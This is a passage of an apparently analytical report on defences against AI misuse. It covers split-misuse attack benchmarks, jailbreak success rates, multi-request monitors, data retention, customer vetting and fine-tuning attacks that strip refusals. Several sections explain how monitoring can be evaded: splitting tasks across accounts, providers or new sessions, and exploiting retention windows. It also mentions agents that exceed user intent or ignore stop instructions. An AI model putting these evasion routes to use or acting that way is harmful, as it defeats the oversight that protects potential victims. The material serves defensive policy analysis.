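Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured both how much split misuse helps an attacker and how well a defender can detect it. Their attacker has two models. One is weak, has no safeguards and runs on the attacker's own computer. The other is a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker gets harmless-looking help from the strong model and uses the weak one to assemble the final answer. The researchers define "misuse uplift" as

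Δ = r(attack) − r(weak),

where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with both models, and r(weak) is the share the weak model completes alone. The defender can link all the requests from one user and tries to flag that user before the task is complete.

The researchers needed new test questions because strong models rarely refused the existing ones. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9 per cent of one leading set. The team used a model to write 4,800 candidates and kept only those that several strong models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused to answer, and weak models usually got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The table gives the percentage of the biology questions answered correctly under each attack.

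| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but split misuse still got about half of the answers from it. It answered about 1 per cent of the original questions but 48 per cent of the harmless-looking parts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the original questions, an ordinary jailbreak worked better than split misuse. Split misuse is therefore likely to become relatively more attractive as developers make their models and classifiers harder to jailbreak.

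Brown and colleagues also checked whether the attacker did better only because the attack used more computation. On questions that a strong model would answer directly, dividing the task made the results worse. The gain on the harmful questions therefore came from getting help that the model would otherwise have refused.

The scores probably overstate how much real help an attacker would get. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were guesses, and the researchers used agreement between models to decide which answers were correct. Answering an exam question about biology is also much easier than making a weapon.

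The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They compared detectors that scored one prompt at a time with detectors that also had a memory of the user's most suspicious earlier prompts.

| Detector | One prompt at a time | With memory |
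|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, as released | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard, with training on examples of the attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The same small classifier did better on ordinary jailbreaks, scoring 0.71 as released and 0.89 after training. Memory helped the larger model much more than the small one, probably because connecting scattered requests takes more reasoning than spotting a single bad request.

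A simple monitor that examined only a user's most recent requests (fewer than 100) failed when harmful requests were a small share of that user's traffic. The better design kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400, but every detector produced substantially more false positives when harmful requests were rare.

Even with an AUC of 0.86, the detector would miss most attackers if it were set to flag very few innocent users. If its scores for attackers and for innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of innocent users would catch about 21 per cent of attackers, up from 6 per cent without memory. The experiment also assumed that the company could trace every request to the right person.

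### Evidence from real attacks

Brown and colleagues cite a car bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb. The case shows that individual questions can look innocent, but it is weaker evidence of uplift, since much of this information is easy to find elsewhere.

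In another case, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used AI models at each stage of recruitment, including cover letters and interview questions. A well-designed classifier would not block a request for help with a cover letter. To detect the fraud, the company running the model had to compare sequences of requests from many users.

The researchers also compare their threat model with misuse that AI companies have reported, including an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Agents often delegate work for innocent reasons, so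 a large task may now be spread across many separate sessions even if nobody divided it to avoid detection.

These cases establish that attackers spread their work across requests, but they can't show how often, because companies can report only what they find.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models with similar capabilities. The change affected only organisations with zero-retention arrangements, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

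Anthropic gave two main reasons for retaining conversations. Some attackers try many versions of a request, hoping that one will work, and some campaigns, such as espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. By default, none of its staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could do so in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system had flagged the content, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

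Even under its ordinary zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Those results can expose a customer who keeps triggering the classifiers, but they are much less useful against misuse split across many requests and accounts, because each request may pass the classifiers on its own.

Thirty days is also short for some of the threats the frameworks describe. In the example above, an attacker who sent one request a day for 44 days would never have more than about 30 on record, and the odds would stay near 1 in 38. The rule therefore suits a cyberattack that takes days or weeks better than a weapons project that takes months. A monitor could keep a running score for each account after deleting the conversations, but with only a score, it would be hard to check whether an old suspicion was justified.

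### What customers objected to

Banks, hospitals and law firms had the most trouble with the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that regulated businesses had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would breach privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law. That probably overstates the legal obstacle, since EU law does not ban 30-day storage outright, but the rule did cause practical difficulties. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business has to notify its own customers and update contracts when it adds another company to those holding its data. Many businesses must also follow rules about who may read legally privileged material, non-public information or drug-safety reports.

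In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that retention posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks across multiple requests. The following week, OpenAI announced that it planned to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement for its retention rule, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, so the work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement, but competition surely added to the pressure.

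EFS wasn't ready in September, and until it was, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For those customers, it suspended a protection it had called essential a few weeks earlier, with no replacement ready. The customers were mostly established businesses, which are unlikely to plan attacks themselves, but a criminal with stolen credentials could use their accounts. The June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

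### Different records for different models on Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock's retention terms depend on which model a customer uses, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* as it stood in early November 2026, before the EFS beta began.

| Models | What AWS keeps for up to 30 days | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, apart from its open-weight ones | Traffic that a classifier has flagged | Eligible customers may request zero retention |
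| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Zero retention through 31 December 2026 for customers eligible for EFS |

If AWS keeps only the traffic a classifier has flagged, a later check can't reconstruct a misuse task that was split into parts that all looked harmless. The terms for Fable give the monitor a complete record of traffic, but leave users with less privacy.

AWS lists no similar retention for other Claude models, so someone who split a task between Fable and a weaker Claude model would leave a full record of only the Fable part. The weaker model's part could matter, as it did in Trajectory Labs' tests of split misuse on Fable 5.1.

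### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic began rolling out EFS on 23 November 2026 (Europa Press, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos*, 2026), and it is now in public beta. The system moves the records to storage that the customer controls, while the provider's automated systems still analyze them.

Suppose a bank uses Fable 5.1 through EFS. It sets up storage in its own cloud account, chooses who may open the records, and can encrypt them with its own keys. Its employees then use the model as before, and the safeguards that check individual requests still apply. The service transfers each prompt and answer to the bank's storage, and according to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Europa Press reports that the bank must keep the records for 30 days.

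An automated monitor then examines a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of a stolen or leaked credential. It also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. If the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can collect the alert from its storage or feed it into the software it uses for other security warnings. The bank's staff then open the underlying records and decide what happened, without review by Anthropic's employees.

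This design addresses the main privacy objection and still gives the monitor a history to examine. It is clearly better than checking requests one at a time and then discarding them. It also assigns the investigation to people who know the business and can quickly tell whether an alert concerns a planned security test.

The design works best when the customer is the victim, as when an outsider has stolen an employee's login or an agent has gone wrong, and much less well when the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the attacker. Restricting EFS to eligible businesses reduces this risk, so how well the safeguard works depends partly on how carefully Anthropic and its partners choose those businesses.

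Customers also need staff to review the new alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out. A large bank has a team for this, but a smaller company may leave alerts unread for days.

Anthropic's announcement omits details that would help outsiders judge the system, including the length of the rolling window, the share of attacks the monitor catches and the rate of false positives. It also doesn't specify whether the monitor can compare one customer's records with another's. If it can't, an attacker with accounts at five businesses would look like five separate users, each much less suspicious.

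### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction on its own, and the new system extends them across related interactions. OpenAI wants it to detect people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, as well as agents that carry on after being told to stop.

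The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's own servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the automated system finds a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal and choose to share the relevant content.

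According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, which the consultancy Convective based partly on OpenAI's implementation guide, OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September of a system that stores records of some interactions. The system writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage when a safety classifier refers an interaction or a sampling policy selects one. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set the storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copies.

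If this account is right, detection depends heavily on the sampling policy, because the system can link only the requests it has recorded. Suppose a split task takes 44 requests, the classifier refers none of them, and the system samples one request in ten at random. The record would then contain about four of the 44, which would raise the odds in the earlier example only to about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI may sample much more often, or concentrate on accounts that already look suspicious, and either would improve detection.

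Private Safety Processing handles a malicious customer better than EFS appears to, because OpenAI receives its own signal. But OpenAI may have to act on a category and a severity rating without reading the content that led to them. An innocent researcher could lose access until an appeal succeeds, and a guilty customer could decline to share the content.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the design was feasible but would be hard to verify, and that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Both companies now leave much of that information with the customer. This makes it harder for the developer to measure its mistakes, because its staff can't read a sample of alerts to check which were right.

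The loss could also slow repairs to the safeguards. Anthropic does not use EFS records to train its models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. It can still learn from its own red-teaming, bug reports and customers outside EFS. But an attack that appears only in a bank's private records may never become a training example unless the bank shares it.

### Session-aware checks on Bedrock

Amazon has started to add memory to Bedrock Guardrails. It announced two session-aware checks on 29 November 2026 (AiSeek, *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview*, 2026). Only approved customers in two US regions can use them so far.

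For each check, the customer's application sends the service the instructions it gave the model and the earlier turns of the conversation. The service then selects the parts relevant to the current turn. One check looks for prompt attacks that build up over several turns or are hidden in a software tool's results. The history should also reduce false positives. For example, a programmer may tell a coding agent to ignore automatically generated files, and a check without context could mistake this for an attempt to override the agent's instructions.

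The other check examines users' prompts and the agent's tool calls. It can flag connections to addresses Amazon knows to be malicious, commands that could expose credentials, and attempts to gain higher privileges on a system. It can also consider what has already happened in the session and flag a call that, in that context, breaches a security principle. The application can then stop the call, ask the user to confirm it, or log it.

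Both checks run through an API that Amazon introduced in June. It returns severity and confidence scores, which customers can use to set their own thresholds, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* says that the API never blocks anything itself and that the customer decides what to do.

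These checks could help a company protect its agent from hostile users or websites. They offer little protection against a customer who is planning an attack, since that customer decides whether to run the checks, what history to send and whether to act on the result. The checks also cover only the session that the application supplies, so someone can start a new session to keep earlier requests from being considered. Amazon has not given performance figures with the preview.

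### Attackers who use several companies

Even perfect monitoring by one company covers only the requests that reach it. In the earlier example, the attacker could spread the 45 requests over five AI companies instead of five accounts with one company. Each company would again receive nine requests, with odds of about 1 in 9,400, but none could combine all 45. Some of the work might also leave no record with any company. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the attacker ran the weaker model privately, so the other model's developer could not have monitored the step that combined the pieces.

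The same gap can exist between platforms that serve the same model. AWS keeps Fable's retained traffic on Bedrock and doesn't share it with Anthropic, and the Google-managed service keeps its records in Google's cloud. Someone who used Fable through both hosts and Anthropic's own platform could leave part of the evidence with each company. Keeping the records separate protects customers' privacy but prevents Anthropic from reconstructing everything one person has done with its model.

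Companies could fill some of this gap without exchanging conversations. If the evidence were independent, each company in the example could share just one number, the factor of about 10.6 by which nine requests had raised the odds. Multiplying five of these factors gives about 134,000, enough to bring the combined odds to 1.3 to 1. Real evidence isn't that tidy, and companies would need common ways to score it and rules to stop one company's false suspicion from following an innocent customer to all the others.

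The companies would also need to know that the five accounts belonged to the same person. Shared payment details or network addresses might reveal this, but a careful attacker can use different ones for each account. Without reliable identities behind the accounts, the companies would have no reason to multiply the five weak scores.

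## Usage policies and customer vetting

Companies that run AI models can forbid misuse, check who their customers are, and cut off customers' access. These measures apply to the customer rather than to the text the customer sends, and each is weak without the others. Customers can ignore a rule that carries no penalty, and closing an account achieves little if its owner can quickly open another under a new name. Knowing who opened each account also makes it easier to link accounts.

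### What a usage policy adds

A customer who uses a model through a host accepts more than one set of rules. According to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, three documents govern that model on Bedrock: the customer's agreement with AWS, AWS's service terms, and the model's own end-user licence. Through the licence, a developer's usage policy can apply to people who otherwise deal only with the host. Microsoft commits to documenting the prohibited uses of its own frontier models and monitors for abuse under its standard product terms.

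Anthropic's usage policy covers subjects such as child safety, elections and cybersecurity, with more detailed guidance for industries such as healthcare and finance, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Outside specialists, including terrorism experts, help the company find weak points by testing its models with difficult prompts. Even vetted security professionals may not use Claude for extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data, or make any request with a stated malicious purpose. An attacker can easily get around the last ban by not stating the purpose.

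A usage policy mainly gives the company grounds to act without having to prove a crime. The people who build classifiers and monitors also use it to decide what to look for. The policy blocks nothing by itself, because an attacker can click to accept it and then ignore it.

Anthropic finds breaches of its usage policy with classifiers, summaries of each account's activity, and signs such as a sudden spike in use. Its staff also watch hacker forums. The mildest response is to add instructions that steer the model away from harm. The company can also stop the answer, warn the customer or, in severe cases, close the account. Tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer showed that it could help people produce spam, so Anthropic added an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

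How far this deters anyone depends on what they have to lose. Let g be what an attacker expects to gain, p the chance that the company catches the misuse, and L the attacker's loss if it does. The threat of losing the account deters the attacker only if

p × L > g.

A security firm that has built its products on Claude could lose millions of dollars if it were banned, while someone with a throwaway account would lose only the few minutes it takes to open another. Capability thresholds are mostly about people with that little to lose, so a usage policy adds little protection against them until the company also checks identities. A verified identity is harder to replace, so a banned user loses more.

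### Four levels of checking

An ordinary cloud account typically requires an email address and a payment method. These checks do not stop organised abuse. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes industrial-scale distillation, in which people copying a model's abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

A use-case form collects more information, but the provider may verify very little of it. In late 2025, AWS asked first-time users of Anthropic's models on Bedrock to describe their company and their plans, and it opened access as soon as they submitted the form. Such a form gives investigators a record they can use later, and a false answer is itself a breach, but neither will stop a determined attacker from filling it in.

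Verified identity is the next level. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals provide an original government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give a legal name, an address and a registration number. These checks tie the account to a real person or company but don't show what they intend to do. They also would not fully solve the nationality problem Anthropic faced in June, because a driving licence doesn't establish citizenship.

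Trusted access, the strictest level, also requires evidence that the customer has a legitimate need and can keep the access secure. Anthropic's programme has three tiers, and the lowest requires little more than a verified identity.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
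| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Proof of professional testing, background checks, stronger security | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

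A testing firm can meet the evidence rule for Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a client reference or similar proof of recent work. These requirements would stop most impostors. But a credit for reporting a flaw shows skill more than honesty, and a capable attacker could earn one.

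Applicants only have to attest to their security controls, so Anthropic partly relies on their word. According to an earlier version of the programme's rules, also from October, Anthropic itself also considers whether someone could divert the access or whether a government could force a customer to hand it over. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

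### From 50 partners to anyone with a passport

Anthropic's first trusted access programme for its strongest cyber models was much more selective. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview would go to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each had code that could be catastrophic if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

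The hosts controlled access similarly. AWS limited the model to an allow-list of organisations in one US region (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud executive, announced a private preview for selected customers.

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, far more than these 200 or so organisations. If 200,000 of them applied and each application took an hour to review, 100 people would need a year to review them all. A programme of that size has to automate most of its checks or make them less thorough.

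In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access and opened the lower tiers to applicants. Every tier now includes a Mythos model. An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply with a passport and a description of their work, and expect an answer in about two days. Six months earlier, Anthropic had restricted a model of this class to companies whose software much of the world relies on.

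The tiers also determine which safeguards apply, so the change is less drastic than it sounds. Defense Access doesn't cover writing exploits, and the safeguards on biology stay in place at every tier. Even so, Anthropic is relying much more on its classifiers to tell defensive work from offensive work, and less on knowing each customer well.

### How trusted access works through a host

Anthropic decides which customers to admit, whichever platform they use. For example, if a hospital runs Claude on Google's Agent Platform, an administrator creates an Anthropic account, links the hospital's Google Cloud project to it by running a command that proves control of the project, and then applies. Once Anthropic approves, the administrator accepts a safety addendum and turns on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. This closes a gap in monitoring, because the Google-managed service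 otherwise keeps its records in Google's cloud.

The process for Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS is similar but has fewer steps. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags for everyone in the programme, but Bedrock does not yet support this, so for now Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention.

On Bedrock, the customers who can get reduced cyber safeguards are those whose conversations no one is required to retain. This retention exemption probably goes to established businesses, which makes abuse less likely, but it removes one of the controls that should make up for a weaker classifier. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the records with the customer, should reduce the problem once Bedrock customers can use it with the programme.

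### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI planned from early on to vet large numbers of users. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added higher tiers for people who could provide further proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify themselves, while companies request access for a team. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. At the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users.

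OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) summarizes the company's approach as "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company has since tightened account security by requiring individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026. Members who don't comply lose their trusted access but keep an ordinary account.

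### Access for biologists

Biology programmes are a closer test of Anthropic's current policy, which has thresholds for weapons but none specific to cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. By August, it had enrolled the first participants in collaboration with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

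The September version of the plan was more careful. Members of the Life Sciences Verification Program get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research, so some protection on biology remains. Researchers can now apply, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the program as one of two ways to get the company's latest Mythos model.

Besides checking identity, OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their affiliation and their authority to apply, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. For example, a request to work on dangerous viruses would make more sense from a vaccine institute than from a marketing company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate scheme that gives a less restricted service to selected institutions that have contracts with OpenAI. The company first examines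 their biosafety and security controls. These controls matter because a laboratory with honest staff could still have an accident or let someone steal its work.

### Trust in place of a block

Platforms use classifiers to check the content of a request and vetting to check who sent it. Vetting helps most when the content doesn't show whether the request is legitimate, as when an accredited testing firm and a criminal ask for the same exploit in the same words.

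The disadvantage of vetting is that an attacker who passes can get every kind of help the tier permits, as often as they like, until someone notices. If 1,000 people apply to a programme, ten of them planning attacks, and vetting turns away nine of the ten, the remaining attacker has this access without needing a jailbreak. A vetting failure can therefore be as serious as a universal jailbreak, although the company has a name and a record to investigate.

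Anthropic said it would manually vet exempt users to meet the ASL-3 standard's requirement for equivalent assurance, checking their organisation's legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. The two higher tiers of the cyber programme broadly match this. The lowest tier falls short for individuals because a passport confirms a person's identity but not that their work is legitimate. That may be acceptable for the limited cyber help on offer, but it would be a poor basis for lifting safeguards on biological weapons.

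Microsoft uses the phrase "trusted users" differently. Its framework suggests sharing a model with defined groups before general release so that Microsoft can learn how it performs. This can reveal problems while few people have access, but it doesn't show that those users should have fewer safeguards.

Developers could measure vetting as they measure classifiers, by paying testers to apply under false identities and publishing how many were approved. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can judge whether a trusted access programme gives equivalent assurance.

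### Stolen credentials

Vetting applies to the person who opened the account, who may not be the person using it. Suppose each approved user has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing a login to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that a team of n users loses at least one is

1 − 0.99^n.

That is about 22 per cent for a team of 25 and 53 per cent for a team of 75. A thorough check on the organisation does not change these figures unless it also covers account security, so Anthropic limits the number of seats in the higher tiers. If a developer console customer exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

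API keys are a particular weakness. They are strings of characters that let software use a model without a person logging in, so anyone who copies a key can use the model. Defense Access currently requires keys to expire within seven days, which could still give a thief enough time for a cyberattack but probably not for a weapons project. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require customers in this tier to stop using these keys. Customers of its console must already turn them off for the two higher tiers.

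Microsoft has dealt with thefts of this kind on Azure. In December 2024 it filed a complaint in a federal court in Virginia against ten unnamed people, and the court made the case public the following month. According to the complaint, the defendants used API keys stolen from paying customers, several of them US companies, to reach OpenAI's models on Azure, and sold access to others. Microsoft later said that users of the scheme had made sexual images of celebrities and other people without their consent.

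The stolen keys belonged to real businesses, which would probably have passed any reasonable identity check. Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July 2024, revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. The court also let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, about seven months after discovering the abuse, Microsoft named four defendants in an amended complaint. They lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

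The case did not involve a capability threshold, and legal action of this kind may well deter other sellers. But if a stolen key had given someone access to dangerous help with biology, a lawsuit months later would have come too late. Rapid detection and short-lived keys matter more than legal action against that kind of harm.

Outsiders may also have reached restricted models. VKTR, a trade publication, ran a headline about an unauthorised group reportedly gaining access to Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI days after its launch. The headline doesn't establish whether the group fooled the vetting, stole a login or used a partner's account, and each would need a different fix.

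### Customers who have customers

Many businesses buy access to a model to build products for other people, so a host may know a lot about a company that sells a chatbot without knowing who uses it. The same problem arises with resellers, whose business is selling access to others and who may have a financial reason not to vet their customers closely.

Anthropic's cyber programme covers only internal work unless a customer gets separate approval for each service or product. It distinguishes three arrangements.

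- In a managed service, the customer's own staff run the model and give clients only finished work, such as a report or a patch. Anthropic accepts applications.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these for defensive work, provided that data retention is on.
- In an unconstrained product, clients can, for example, write their own prompts. Anthropic does not yet allow these.

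Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when people can steer the model directly, and much lower when they can only get a specific result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, follows this design by using Mythos to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit.

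This is a sensible way to handle unknown users, because safety no longer depends on identifying every one of them. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The company offering the scan therefore has to make sure that its client owns the code or has permission to test it.

For coding tools and other platforms built on Claude, Anthropic instead has users apply to it directly for verification, through a link the platform gives them, so the platform does not have to vouch for its customers. However, this works only for users who want special access, and Anthropic may not know who the platform's other users are.

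Customers who serve clients without approval breach the programme's terms and can be removed, but Anthropic has to discover the breach first, and a customer who resells access will not report it. On shared plans for small teams, access applies to every user, so the customer cannot separate approved internal work from other work.

### Whether the law should require identity checks

Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their customers, and some governments and researchers have proposed similar duties for cloud companies. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who buy through foreign resellers. The rule would also have required them to report some training of large AI models. Egan and Heim had suggested in 2023 that companies renting out computing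 power should identify customers who use enough of it to train a frontier model.

Both proposals mainly target people who rent computing power. Someone who misuses a finished model needs far less computing power, and might stay well below any limit on the amount used. A rule to support capability thresholds would therefore have to depend on what the model can do.

The best argument for a legal duty to vet customers is that voluntary checks reward the least careful company. If one host asks for a passport and another asks only for a credit card, attackers will certainly choose the second, and honest customers may too. A common rule would remove that advantage. It would also help companies link accounts that belong to one person, and would give investigators an initial lead.

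Privacy is the main objection to identity checks. People ask AI models about their health, their legal troubles and their politics, and some would stop if the company held a copy of their passport. A store of identity documents is also a target for thieves, and a government could demand to know who asked what. For a journalist or a dissident, those risks could easily outweigh the benefit of using the model.

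Identity checks also exclude people who lack suitable documents, and may exclude volunteers who maintain important software but have no employer to vouch for them. Companies may fail because the provider considers their country risky, regardless of their own conduct. The US government takes part in reviewing every new organisation, including foreign ones, at the top tier of Anthropic's programme. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States, although Glasswing already had partners in more than 15 countries.

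Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A developer can therefore put a firm at a disadvantage to its rivals by refusing its application. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. If the law requires developers to vet customers, it should also require them to give reasons for their decisions and allow an independent appeal. Otherwise, the vetting requirement would strengthen developers' control over a market they also sell to.

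Both sets of objections are much stronger against checks on every user than against checks on the few who want dangerous capabilities. Most people never need help with a pathogen or an exploit, so they can use a model with its classifiers on. A narrow duty would apply only when a provider lifts a safeguard tied to a capability threshold. The provider would have to verify the customer, secure the account and keep enough records to investigate misuse. Several developers already do much of this voluntarily. A law could stop a competitor from offering the same capability to customers it has not vetted, although it could not impose these checks on someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

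## What safeguards inside the model add to filters outside it

A platform's filters, monitoring and identity checks don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, so only safeguards in the weights can limit what they get. Developers can train a model to refuse, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or try to erase knowledge it has already learned. These methods leave very different amounts of dangerous ability in the model, which matters as soon as somebody starts to modify it.

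### Refusal training

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In later refusal training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model is likely to decline harmful requests. This changes the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning can then restore the hidden abilities.

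In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an attacker who has the weights can undo refusals. They tried 40 versions of each of nine kinds of attack on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, since a compliant model that has lost its knowledge is little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. In smaller trials, two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify.

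Hossain and colleagues tested seven published techniques for hardening models against these attacks, and the techniques mostly failed. On two of the three models, four of the techniques left the average harmfulness score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' accuracy on the knowledge test from around 40 per cent to under 10 per cent, and the attacks still worked. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best of these defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers test them, although inventors of such defences often report thousands.

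Refusals can also fail when nobody has modified the model's weights. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but that low-skill attackers got past its refusals 98 to 100 per cent of the time. A high refusal rate on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand persistent misuse.

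### Removing dangerous training data

If a model never learns something, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents relevant to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms. In the stricter version, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

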